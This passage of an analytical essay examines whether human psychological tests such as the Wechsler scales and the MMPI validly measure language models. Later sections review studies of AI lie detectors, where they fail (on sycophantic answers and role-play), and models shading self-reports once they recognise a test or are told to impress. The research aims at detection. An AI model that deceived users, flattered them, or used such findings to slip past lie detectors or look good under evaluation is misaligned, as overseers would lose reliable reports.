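Researchers estimate an item's intercept and loading separately for each group and compare them. If the loadings match but machines have a higher intercept, the item measures the same ability in both groups, but machines score higher on it than people of equal ability. Their raw scores therefore can't be compared with people's. If the loadings differ, the item doesn't measure the ability equally well in both groups.

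In Digit Span, people have to remember the digits, while a model can reread them. The invented figures below show how this difference affects performance on a nine-digit item. The human column uses the Rasch model with an item difficulty of 2, and the model column assumes that the model copies visible digits correctly 99% of the time.

| Memory ability | Chance of success, person | Chance of success, model that can reread the digits |
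|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 99% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | 88% | 99% |

Invariance fails in every row. A correct answer is evidence of a good memory in a person, because people with good memories succeed much more often, but not in the model, because its chance of success is the same whatever its memory is like. In the straight-line equation, the model's loading is zero. All ten models in the 2024 Wechsler study repeated nine digits, which shows that they can copy nine digits but is not evidence that they have good memories.

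Researchers could demonstrate the difference by limiting how much earlier text the model can access. A person's chance of success falls gradually as the string of digits gets longer. If the model can't store the digits elsewhere, its success should drop from near certainty to guesswork as soon as the digits fall outside that limit.

A score can still be useful when invariance fails. Copying becomes difficult if the text is long enough, and a model that makes mistakes in a string of a thousand digits may also make them when it copies figures from a long financial report. The result matters to anyone who wants to use a model for that work. But it would be a mistake to call the ability working memory and assume that it correlates with everything working memory correlates with in people.

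A subtest's loading on the general factor in people doesn't show what the subtest would reveal about a machine. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of series completion. People's success at it is closely related to the general factor, yet a simple program can do it. Reading distorted letters probably has little relation to the general factor, but it was hard for machines in 2012.

Invariance can also fail between two language models. Sühr and colleagues discuss MMLU, a popular benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. If extra training on law raised a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points in law but lowered it by 40 in chemistry, the model would gain about 176 correct answers and lose about 121, so its total score would rise. Few people would say that the model had become more intelligent, although some researchers describe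 MMLU as a measure of general intelligence.

Testing for invariance requires many answers from many test-takers in each group, and researchers haven't agreed on what a group of machines would be. Some treat each model as one individual, while others ask a single model the same questions many times and treat the answers as a population. Sühr and colleagues take the second approach in their worked example, where GPT-4 failed the test of invariance on a personality questionnaire. There seems to be no comparable study of the Wechsler subtests, so the case against Digit Span is based on how the task works.

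### How many people scored 150

An index of 150 is 50 points above average, or 3.33 standard deviations. On a normal curve, about one person in 2,300 scores that high. The WAIS-IV was normed on 2,200 people, according to *Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale—Fourth Edition* (Canivez, 2010), an independent review of the test, so we would expect about one person in the whole sample to score that high.

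Each test-taker is compared only with people in the same age band, a much smaller group than the full sample of 2,200. According to Pearson's brochure for the WAIS-IV, the sample has 13 age bands, which average 169 people each. The table shows how many people in a band of that size should reach a given index score.

| Index score | Share of people at or above it | Expected number in a band of 169 |
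|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15.9% | 27 |
| 130 | 2.3% | 4 |
| 145 | 0.13% | 0.2 |
| 150 | 0.04% | 0.07 |

A band of this size has only about a 7% chance of containing anyone with an index of 150, so the score has to come from a calculation rather than a count of real people. The working-memory index combines Digit Span and Arithmetic, each with a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 3 and a maximum of 19. If the two correlate at 0.6, a plausible figure for such tests, their sum has a standard deviation of 3 × √(2 + 2 × 0.6), or 5.4. Two maximum scores add up to 38, which is 18 points, or 3.35 standard deviations, above the mean of 20. That gives an index of 150, so GPT-4o's index is just the result of two maximum scores.

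The same problem affects the lowest scores. An index of 50 is as rare as one of 150 because both are equally far from the average. GPT-4 Turbo scored 150 for working memory and 50 for perceptual reasoning, and a typical age band would have nobody at either level.

These limits matter less for broad comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo clearly did better than almost everyone on one set of tasks and worse than almost everyone on the other, and a larger norm sample would hardly change that. Publishers can also smooth their tables across neighbouring age bands, so that each band's norms draw on data from the others. But the norms can't support fine distinctions at the extremes, such as ranking GPT-4o's 150 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 145.

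A norm sample of machines would raise a different problem. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue that machines have no natural population and call the idea of an average machine "ridiculous". Programmers can make a machine behave in any way that a computer can, including failing the easy items and passing the hard ones. Public leaderboards list thousands of language models, but the many variants among them can distort a percentile. A model that beats 800 of the 1,000 models on a leaderboard is at the 80th percentile. If someone then uploads 500 variants of a stronger model, the first model drops to the 53rd percentile without having changed.

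Researchers can avoid this by using a fixed reference, such as the time people need for each task, as METR's time horizon does. Human norms also remain the right comparison for some purposes. For example, an employer choosing between a person and a model for a job needs to know which does it better.

### Published and unpublished questions

A model's training data may include test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. A person who has seen the answers to an IQ test gets a misleading score too, but an examiner can usually ask whether they have taken it before. Developers rarely publish enough about their training data for a tester to check for contamination.

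Comparing models' scores on a public test and a private one gives some idea of the size of the contamination problem. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, a short conference paper by Jaš and Gams from October 2025, uses scores from TrackingAI.org, a website that gives IQ-style tests to models. The public test is Mensa Norway's online test, which anyone can take, and the private one is a set of questions written to avoid contamination.

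| | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, May 2024 | about 80 | about 70 |
| Best model, September 2025 | about 140 | about 125 |

Older models also did relatively well on the public test, while the best scores on the private test came mainly from recent models. Jaš and Gams suggest that the older models may have seen material about the Mensa questions during training. This is reasonable, but the 15-point difference could also arise because one test is harder or uses a different scale. Checking this would require scores from people who took both tests, and Jaš and Gams report none.

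Contamination can't account for most of the improvement, because the best score rose by about 55 points on the private test, nearly as much as the 60 points on the public one. The paper's forecasts deserve less weight. They extend a straight line to an IQ of about 170 on the public test by September 2026. Only about one person in 650,000 should score that high, so an ordinary norm sample is too small to establish what level of performance corresponds to a score of 170.

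A better experiment would give both sets of questions to people as well as models. Suppose a model gets 90% of the published questions right and 75% of the new ones, while people get 60% and 55%. The new questions are evidently a little harder, which explains 5 points of the model's 15-point drop. The other 10 points are a rough estimate of how much the model gained from having seen the published test. The estimate is rough because the new questions might be harder for models than for people for some other reason.

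Even if a test is kept secret, a model can train on thousands of puzzles that follow the same rules. This is much like the student program's built-in rules for number series, except that the model learns the rules from examples. People also improve with practice, but no person practises on that scale.

Contamination affects some subtests much more than others. A model that has memorised the answer to a vocabulary question will get that question right even if it can define few other words. Memorising the published Digit Span strings makes little difference, because the model can copy any nine digits from the prompt. New questions would make the vocabulary score more trustworthy, but Digit Span would still not test the model's memory.

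### The AIQ Benchmark

The AIQ Benchmark, published by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues in May 2026, addresses several of these problems. It rebuilds Wechsler-style subtests with 428 new multiple-choice items, many of them generated by a program, that are hard enough to separate models with top Wechsler scores. The strings in the working-memory subtests run from 2 to 1,600 symbols, and the model must pick out an exact copy, a reversed copy or the correctly sorted version.

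The algebra subtests are based on Figure Weights, with up to four balanced scales instead of three. In one difficult item, three hearts balance a rectangle and a triangle, two rectangles balance two squares and a heart, and three squares balance a heart and a triangle. The question is what balances five rectangles. If a heart weighs 8 units, a triangle must weigh 13, a rectangle 11 and a square 7. Five rectangles then weigh 55, the same as two hearts and three triangles. One subtest describes the scales in words, and the other shows them in pictures.

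The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six Gemini models, in order of release. A model that guessed would get about 20% on vocabulary, algebra and pattern completion, which have five options per item, and 25% on the other subtests.

| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
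| Algebra in words | 46.2 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 89.7 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Matching a digit string | 66.7 | 72.2 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing digits | 38.9 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting digits | 61.1 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sorting digits and letters | 50.0 | 77.8 | 94.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pattern completion | 28.9 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 84.4 | 80.0 |
| Algebra in pictures | 30.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 92.3 | 97.4 |
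| Anomaly detection (what is missing) | 53.1 | 55.1 | 53.1 | 63.3 | 69.4 | 79.6 |

Despite its name, the AIQ doesn't produce a quotient with a mean of 100. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues describe the benchmark as normed on models, but they compare each later model with a single reference, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They estimate that the odds of a correct answer are 52 times higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the older model has a 10% chance of answering an item correctly, the newer one has a chance of about 85%. One reference model is enough to show progress, but it can't supply the standard deviation that a standard score needs.

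Galatzer-Levy and colleagues graph the results for OpenAI's models, from o1-mini to GPT-5.4, without giving exact percentages. They report that progress in visual reasoning was similarly uneven.

Longer strings kept the working-memory subtests useful for only a few generations of models. Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro both got all 72 of these items right. The longer strings also don't test memory, since each string stays in the prompt next to the possible answers. Once the questions were in a suitable format, a few lines of code that compare, reverse and sort strings could get a perfect score on all four subtests. The new items solve the problem of Wechsler scores that are too close to the maximum, but the objections about simple programs and invariance still apply.

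Rare words are generally harder for people, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues chose many of them to make the vocabulary subtest more difficult. Models did about equally well on rare and common words, which may mean that word frequency doesn't determine difficulty for them as it does for people. However, with at least 95% of answers correct, there is little room for any pattern of difficulty to appear.

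### The gap between words and pictures

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude from the AIQ that models reason much better in words than in pictures, that this reflects a bias in their architecture, and that making models larger may not be enough to correct it. The two algebra subtests are the best evidence because they use the same kind of problem and differ mainly in how they present it.

That evidence supports the claim for the older models but not for the newest. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored about 20 percentage points higher in words than in pictures, but the difference was one item out of 39 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and disappeared for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If an architectural limitation caused the gap on problems of this difficulty, it was not very deep, because ordinary development removed it in a few generations.

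Anomaly detection is better evidence that a visual weakness remains. Each item shows a picture with something missing, such as a person's nose or the straps of a backpack. Accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% for the first three models, then rose, reaching 79.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed 10 of the 49 items. This is its lowest score on the benchmark, though it scored almost the same on pattern completion. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues call this area of visual ability "largely stagnant", which describes the first three models better than the last three.

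The result doesn't show why the model missed those ten items. Anomaly detection has no text version, so we can't tell whether the model struggled with the images or with the question itself. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also report no human scores on the AIQ. They made the pictures with an image generator and then edited out a detail, sometimes a subtle one, so people might miss a few as well. They suggest that models lack the internal representation of the world needed to infer what should be there, but acknowledge that too little visual training data could also explain the gap.

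The response format also affected scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash got the lowest possible score on Wechsler Picture Completion, where it had to name the missing part, but 53% on the AIQ version, where it chose from four options. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 37% of the answers. A model can apparently recognise a missing part more easily than it can name one. An AIQ score therefore can't be read as a score on a harder Wechsler test, even when the two subtests look alike.

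Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect to replace the items regularly, because several subtests are already too easy for new models. They also warn against assuming that a model uses the same mechanisms as a person doing the same task.

### Whether to stop using human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new ones for AI. They compare a model's IQ to a reading from a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse to measure.

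One argument against interpreting a model's score like a person's is that psychologists fitted the test to people, so its norms and factor loadings may not hold for models. Another is that categories such as working memory describe regularities in human behaviour, and models may vary along quite different dimensions. On this view, researchers would need to establish both the trait and the scoring again for models before they could interpret a score in the usual way.

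Sühr and colleagues also object that many studies were unlikely to refute the claims they were testing. They follow the psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued that a good theory should be put through tests it would probably fail if it were false. Suppose a researcher claims that Digit Span measures working memory in language models. A high score is weak evidence for this, because a model could also get one by copying the digits. A correct prediction that models with higher scores will do better on another task, one that requires memory but no copying, would be more convincing.

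Sühr and colleagues also warn of practical harm, because headlines about models passing the bar exam may encourage people to trust the models with legal work. They give the example of three lawyers whom an American judge penalised for citing cases that an AI system had invented. The example shows that misplaced trust is dangerous, but they give no evidence that a bar exam score had influenced the lawyers.

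The heart-rate comparison is also too strong for ability tests. A robot has no pulse, but a model given Digit Span does produce the right digits. Its score describes its performance, and the dispute is over how much else can be inferred from it. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can provide useful insights. Their argument is convincing against unsupported claims about traits, but it doesn't justify a general instruction to stop using human tests on models.

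The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks by arguing that a test can rank models reliably even if it doesn't measure a trait. When researchers rebuilt the test sets for two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the models' accuracy changed but their order stayed much the same. Sühr and colleagues agree that such rankings are useful but point out that they are stable only among models trained on the same data. A person and a language model have learned from very different material, so a model that beats people on one vocabulary test might lose to them on another.

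Tests designed for AI would face many of the same difficulties. Sühr and colleagues themselves list the open questions: whether a model is an individual or a population, what a representative sample of models would be, which traits are worth measuring, and how to keep a test valid when models change so quickly. Psychologists began to suspect in the 1970s that working memory was distinct from short-term memory, and they took about 25 years to gather good evidence. If an AI-specific test took even a tenth of that time to develop, several generations of models would come out before it was ready.

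Unlike psychologists testing people, researchers testing a model can change its training data, internal settings or prompt, give the test again from a fresh start, and see whether the score changes as their theory predicts. This is a large advantage because such experiments could show fairly quickly whether a proposed trait affects the answers, though researchers still have to propose the trait.

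Until better tests exist, human batteries can still reveal specific failures, as Picture Completion did in how models handle images. That result is informative whether or not models have a perceptual IQ or visual abilities organised like a person's.

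## The MMPI: items chosen by group differences, and checks on how questions are answered

Unlike the questions on an intelligence test, the statements in the MMPI have no correct answers. A scorer can't look up whether someone should answer "true" to a statement about sleeping badly, and the person may be mistaken about their sleep or have a reason to mislead. Around 1940, the psychologist Starke Hathaway and the neurologist J. C. McKinley, both at the University of Minnesota, found a way to score such answers without assuming they were accurate.

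### Choosing statements by comparing groups

Their method, criterion keying, selects the items that separate known groups. For each diagnosis, Hathaway and McKinley worked roughly as follows:

1. They gathered statements from textbooks, case notes and older questionnaires, and cut the pool to about 500.
2. They gave the pool to patients with the diagnosis and to people without one, mostly visitors to the university hospital.
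3. They compared how many people in each group answered "true" to each statement.
4. They kept the statements on which the groups differed by more than chance would explain, and gave a point for whichever answer was more common among the patients.
5. They tried the finished scale on new patients.

In this invented example, 50 patients with depression and 200 visitors answer three statements.

| Statement | Patients answering "true" | Visitors answering "true" | Difference in standard errors | Decision |
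|---|---|---|---|---|
| I wake up several times a night | 60% | 25% | 4.7 | Keep, with a point for "true" |
| I enjoy team games | 30% | 52% | −2.8 | Keep, with a point for "false" |
| I worry about the future | 56% | 50% | 0.8 | Drop |

The standard error is the typical size of a difference that arises by chance:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)(1/50 + 1/200))

Here p is the share of people in the two groups combined who answer "true". For the statement about waking, p is 80 ÷ 250, or 0.32, which gives a standard error of 7.4 percentage points. The difference of 35 points is therefore 4.7 standard errors. A common rule is to keep statements on which the groups differ by more than two standard errors. Even if none of the 500 statements had any connection with depression, about 23 would meet that rule by chance, so the developer has to check the scale on new patients.

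A person's raw score is the number of points, which the scorer converts to a T-score (mean 50, standard deviation 10).

Only the statement about team games separates the groups, although the one about worry looks more relevant to depression. People have trouble guessing which answer to such an item will count against them. The method also doesn't require accurate answers. Paul Meehl, who studied under Hathaway, argued in 1945 that an answer is behaviour whose meaning researchers have to discover. A woman who says she wakes several times a night may sleep soundly, but her answer is still informative if depressed patients tend to give it. This makes criterion keying attractive for testing language models, since nobody has to assume that a model's descriptions of itself are correct.

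However, the scale will pick up any difference between the groups. If the patients are older than the visitors, some of the selected statements will measure age.

Later editions moved away from choosing items by group differences. The MMPI-2 of 1989 had a new norm sample of about 2,600 people and kept the original clinical scales largely unchanged. It also added 15 content scales, which psychologists built by grouping statements by subject and then refining the groups statistically. The clinical scales correlated strongly with one another, partly because patients with quite different diagnoses are all unhappy. In 2003 psychologists published restructured scales that measure this general unhappiness on a separate scale called Demoralization. The MMPI-3 uses updated versions of the restructured scales and omits the original clinical ones.

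### L, F, K, VRIN and TRIN

Hathaway and McKinley knew that some people would answer carelessly or try to make an impression, so the MMPI includes validity scales, which check how a person answered. Five of those in the MMPI-2 matter most here:

- L (Lie) has 15 statements about small faults that nearly everyone has, such as occasional bad temper. A person who denies most of them is probably presenting too good a picture.
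- F (Infrequency) has 60 statements that fewer than about one person in ten answers in the scored direction. An ordinary person should therefore get no more than about 6 points, while someone who flips a coin for every answer gets about 30. Severe illness and exaggerated symptoms also raise F.
- K (Defensiveness) detects subtler self-protection. Its developers found most of its 30 statements by criterion keying, comparing people without a diagnosis with psychiatric patients whose clinical scores looked normal. Scorers add all or part of K to five of the clinical scores to correct for defensiveness.
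- VRIN (Variable Response Inconsistency) uses pairs of statements with similar or opposite meanings, and counts contradictory answers.
- TRIN (True Response Inconsistency) uses only pairs with opposite meanings, such as "I am usually calm" and "I am usually tense". Many "true" answers to both statements indicate that the person agrees with everything.

Random answering and yes-saying need separate scales. A person who answers at random contradicts themselves on about half of all pairs of statements. A person who answers "true" 90% of the time, whatever the statement, agrees with both statements in a pair with opposite meanings 81% of the time. But on pairs with similar meanings, that person gives different answers only 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and so looks fairly consistent.

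| Way of answering | L | F | K | VRIN | TRIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Raised | Very high | Average | Very high | Near average |
| Always "true" | Very low | Very high | Very low | Near average | Very high |
| Too favourably | High | Low or average | High | Average | Average |
| Exaggerating symptoms | Low | Very high | Low | Average | Average |

Someone who always answers "true" scores very low on L and K, because "false" earns the point on every L statement and all but one of the K statements. A low L score therefore indicates frankness only if the TRIN score is normal.

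### GPT-3.5's psychiatric profile

Speed (2023), in *Assessing the nature of large language models*, gave the MMPI-2 to GPT-3.5 as part of a wider set of tests at Sandia National Laboratories. In June 2023 she typed in the statements one at a time, which took over three and a half hours, after asking the model to pretend that it was not an AI. It answered "true" to 77% of them. With male norms, its T-scores included:

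| Scale | T-score |
|---|---|
| TRIN | 120 |
| VRIN | 61 |
| F | 98 |
| L | 35 |
| K | 30 |
| Schizophrenia | 96 |
| Hypomania (manic symptoms) | 85 |
| Paranoia | 83 |
| Psychasthenia (anxiety and obsessive thoughts) | 81 |
| Hysteria | 37 |

Speed notes that a TRIN score above 80 invalidates a profile. She interprets this one anyway, arguing from the normal VRIN score and other signs that the model wasn't answering at random. She concludes that GPT-3.5 displays severe psychopathology if the profile is valid.

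A normal VRIN score doesn't show that the profile is valid, because yes-saying leaves VRIN near average. The clinical scores also fit yes-saying. Most statements on the Schizophrenia, Hypomania, Paranoia and Psychasthenia scales earn a point for "true", and GPT-3.5 scored very high on all four. Most Hysteria statements earn a point for "false", and its score there was low. The simplest explanation is that the model tended to answer "true" regardless of the statement.

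Another of Speed's results supports this. GPT-3.5 scored above the human average for impression management on the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire with roughly equal numbers of statements scored in each direction. An L score of 35 would instead suggest that the model made no effort to look good. Speed tried to repeat the MMPI-2 in July but stopped at statement 190 because the model would no longer keep up the pretence, so there is no second profile to compare.

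### MindShift and its hundred personas

In *MindShift*, the largest study of the MMPI with language models, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) used MMPI-2 statements to test whether models can take on a described personality. They began with 100 short personas, such as a vegetarian swimmer with a new job in advertising. They added to each a description of one trait from the 15 content scales, which include Anxiety, Anger, Cynicism and Low Self-Esteem. Each trait had a strong, a weak and an opposite ("negative") version. For Anger, the strong version describes a persona who often gets angry and loses control, and the opposite version describes a pacifist who rarely gets angry.

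This gave 45 sets of 100 personas for each model, plus the 100 personas with no added trait. Each statement was in a separate prompt, so the model's earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The prompt ended partway through a sentence reporting the persona's answer, and the model completed it with "true" or "false". This format also suits base models, which haven't had instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

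Average scores for models and people differed too much for Vasiliuk and colleagues to use the human norms, so they calculated T-scores from the pooled answers of 41 models, including answers given with the added traits. A T-score of 60 on Depression therefore means a score one standard deviation above the average for that pool, and doesn't correspond to any level of depression in a person.

They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the statements on a scale agree with one another. For a scale of k statements with an average correlation of r:

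alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Most models had alpha values around 0.8, similar to those for people. A scale of 25 statements reaches 0.8 even if the average correlation between statements is only 0.14. Alpha was lower in models with high scores on VRIN, the inconsistency scale, and results from models scoring above 80, the usual limit for people, were untrustworthy. VRIN evidently also works for models.

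In large instruction-tuned models from the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, the strong descriptions moved scores in the expected direction 98 to 100% of the time, and the opposite descriptions did so 95 to 97% of the time. A stricter measure also tests whether the weak description raises the score and the strong one raises it further. A version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on this measure, at 0.913.

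| Model | Strict accuracy, base version | Strict accuracy, instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.811 | 0.911 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.720 | 0.842 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.738 | 0.845 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.707 | 0.553 |

Vasiliuk and colleagues excluded the instruction-tuned Falcon from their validity analysis because it answered "true" 96% of the time, which TRIN flagged. But they kept it in their tables, and suggest that its scores may have risen because instruction tuning made Falcon's traits more pronounced. Its habit of answering "true" explains the scores better. Tuning raised nearly all of Falcon's content scores, but its Health Concerns score fell from 61 to 43, and most statements on that scale earn a point for "false". The base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored within five points of the tuned Falcon on every scale, so it may also have answered "true" to most statements.

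The persona results don't support the study's conclusion that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in language models. An actor who is told to play an anxious character can answer a questionnaire as that character would. This shows that the actor understands anxiety and the statements about it, but not whether the actor is anxious. The models' task was also fairly easy, since the added descriptions often resemble the statements. The strong version for Social Discomfort, for example, describes someone who is very shy and dislikes crowds.

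Vasiliuk and colleagues chose the MMPI partly because test-takers can't easily tell what its statements are meant to measure. But they used the content scales, whose purpose is the most obvious, and left out the criterion-keyed clinical scales because these mix several traits and correlate strongly with one another. The clinical scales would have been a harder test. To match depressed patients' answer to a statement about team games, a model playing a depressed person would have needed to learn a pattern that the wording doesn't reveal.

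The study does look for links between scale scores and behaviour. Models with higher Defensiveness scores gave longer answers on two sets of reasoning questions (correlations of 0.74 and 0.81). On one of those sets, models with higher Depression scores changed their answers more often when the researchers reworded a polite request as a rude one (correlation of 0.78). This is the right kind of evidence, but with 18 scales and several outcomes to compare, a few high correlations could be due to chance, so the same links would have to appear in new models. Vasiliuk and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for how a model should answer, and MindShift is best used to test how well models follow a persona.

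### Groups of models that differ in conduct

To apply criterion keying to AI, researchers would need groups of models already known to behave differently, just as Hathaway and McKinley needed patients with a diagnosis. They might sort models by whether they deceive users in realistic tasks, give both groups a large pool of questions, and keep the questions that the groups answer differently. They would have to sort the models by something other than their questionnaire answers, because a model's descriptions of itself may not predict its conduct.

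Having only a few models to compare is a serious obstacle. Suppose there are five deceptive models and five honest ones, and each answers an irrelevant yes-or-no question at random, with yes and no equally likely. The chance that the question separates the two groups perfectly is 2 × (1/2)^10, or 1 in 512. A pool of 500 such questions would contain about one that separated the groups perfectly by luck, and many that came close.

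The groups would also differ in other ways. If three of the deceptive models came from one company, the scale might detect that company's writing style. Researchers can reduce this problem by training two copies of one model on data that differ only in whether the assistant lies. A scale that separates the copies would still have to work on models that became deceptive in some other way.

### A lie detector made of unrelated questions

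The closest attempt at criterion keying for AI is the lie detector in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), which Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues built from 48 yes-or-no questions. They counted a false answer as a lie only if the model answered the same question correctly under normal conditions. Their two groups were 1,280 lies and 1,280 honest answers from GPT-3.5, which they had instructed either to lie or to be truthful.

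After each answer they asked the 48 questions, returning to the same point in the conversation every time. Some questions were about lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Others were factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and the rest were ambiguous or meaningless, including one in an invented language. The detector combines the answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, using logistic regression:

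ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = constant + weight₁ × answer₁ + … + weight₄₈ × answer₄₈

P is the probability that the model has just lied. The calculation weights the answers to separate lies from honest statements as well as possible. Unlike the original MMPI procedure, it keeps every question and gives each its own weight, but as with the MMPI, nobody has to explain why a question works. Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether it had just lied was useless, because it never admitted it.

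The table gives the detector's AUC, which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 instructed to lie, new topics | Above 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 instructed to lie about one topic only | 0.98 |
| Alpaca-7B instructed to lie | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B instructed to lie | 0.80 |
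| Role-play in which lying helps, such as selling unhealthy dogs | 0.76 |
| Wrong answers prompted by a misleading set of examples | 0.69 |
| Wrong answers that agree with the user's suggestion | 0.42 |

The detector did worse as the lies became less like the ones it had learned from. When the model agreed with a user's mistake, the detector did slightly worse than guessing. A version that used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves raised the AUC in this case to 0.74, but testers can't always get those probabilities. The factual questions were nearly useless in role-play, with an AUC of 0.53, because a model playing a dishonest dog seller still answers questions about Venezuela correctly.

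The detector seems to measure a temporary state more than a past lie. Its output correlated at 0.84 to 0.96 with the probability that the model would lie in its next answers. It could miss a lie if the model had since been told to be truthful, and raise a false alarm if the model had been told to lie but hadn't yet done so. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared a model instructed to lie with the same model instructed to be honest, so the questions detect whatever those instructions change. A scale for finding models that are dishonest in general would need groups of models that differ in general honesty.

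These results come from models that are now several generations old, but researchers still use follow-up questions. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) uses the answers to predict whether a model has solved a benchmark question correctly and to detect manipulated models. The predictions often matched those of methods that use a model's internal activity. The predictions depend on the answers varying from case to case, which may not happen in very weak models.

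*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports mixed results from adding an exchange before applying a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. In the exchange, the user asks whether the model responded truthfully and the model says yes. The researchers wrote the "yes" themselves, so only the internal activity could be informative. In Llama models, the exchange made no difference on one dataset, helped slightly on another and a great deal on a third. In Qwen models, it made the detector worse. A question that helps detect lies in one family of models may therefore need to be checked again in another, much as an MMPI scale has to work on new patients.

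### More favourable answers to a recognised questionnaire

The L and K scales detect people who present themselves too favourably. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits to look for the same tendency. They varied how many items the model saw at once, from 1 to 20, and started a new session for each batch.

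GPT-4's self-ratings became more favourable as the batches grew. As the batch size increased from 1 item to 20, its scores rose on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, which people generally consider desirable, and fell on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. The average change was 1.20 human standard deviations, or 12 points on a T-score scale. With batches of 10 items, the change ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4, and was generally larger in newer and bigger models.

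Salecha and colleagues think the models recognise that they are taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Larger batches might also affect answers because a model may keep its later answers consistent with its earlier ones. But when GPT-4 saw only one item, telling it that it was taking a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items at once. Recognition therefore probably accounts for a good part of the effect.

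Yes-saying also explains some of the change. When the researchers reworded every item so that agreement indicated the opposite end of the trait, the change fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54. Paraphrasing the items or shuffling their order made little difference. The answers were also consistent, with alpha above 0.8 on each trait, so high reliability does not rule out this bias.

Some of the MindShift scores look like favourable self-presentation as well. The chat version of Llama-2 7B scored 67 on L and 64 on K, compared with 54 and 51 for the base version. Its scores fell on nearly all the content scales, but Health Concerns rose from 50 to 54. The chat model may instead have answered "false" more often, which would raise L, K and Health Concerns and lower most of the others.

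Test developers can also make it harder for respondents to make themselves look good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answer as 50 invented people. Each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The models rated 60 statements separately in the ordinary format, then in a second format saw the same statements in 30 pairs and indicated which statement in each pair was more accurate. The paired statements were about equally desirable but concerned different traits (one might be about tidiness and the other about friendliness), so neither was obviously the better choice.

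The instruction to impress produced a significant shift in all 45 combinations of model and trait with separate ratings, but in only 4 with matched pairs. The pairs recovered the personalities of the invented people somewhat less accurately, though they also yielded half as many answers. Okada and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how desirable the statements were, and checked the ratings against human norms. The experiment shows that models can fake on request and that matched pairs make this much harder, but it doesn't measure how much models favour themselves without being told to.

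### Validity scales for a model's confidence

Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, rebuilt several MMPI validity scales to check how models report confidence in their own answers. Twenty models answered 524 questions. For most of these questions, they then chose whether to keep or withdraw their answer and whether to bet that it was correct. Unlike an MMPI statement, each question has a correct answer, so the researcher can check the self-report directly. In this version, L is the share of wrong answers that the model keeps, K is the share of wrong answers that it bets on, and Fp is the share of correct answers that it withdraws.

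DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B failed the checks. Qwen kept 97% of its wrong answers, so whether it kept an answer was almost no indication of whether the answer was right. Among the 16 models that passed, the correlation between keeping an answer and being right was still weak, averaging 0.18.

Cacioli describes the failed models' confidence as carrying little or no information, but this doesn't fit DeepSeek-R1. Its correlation was −0.80, so it usually withdrew correct answers and kept wrong ones. Reversing its choices would have given a user a better guide to which answers were correct than any other model's choices did. It also bet on 37% of its correct answers while withdrawing them, so it may have misunderstood the instruction to withdraw. A validity scale can detect a problem like this without identifying its cause.

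The checks can also miss uninformative answers. When Cacioli tested them on simulated response patterns, they passed one that kept 80% of answers at random. Catching that pattern requires a separate test of whether correct answers are kept more often than wrong ones.

The study also reports that 161 of 486 questions significantly separated the models that passed from those that failed, and proposes using them in a shorter test. This method is close to criterion keying. Only about 24 questions would be expected to reach the usual significance threshold by chance, but the models were grouped by their answers to the same battery, and only four failed. Like Hathaway and McKinley's scales, the shorter test would have to be shown to work on test-takers whose answers were not used to choose the items.

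## Big Five questionnaires and how models behave

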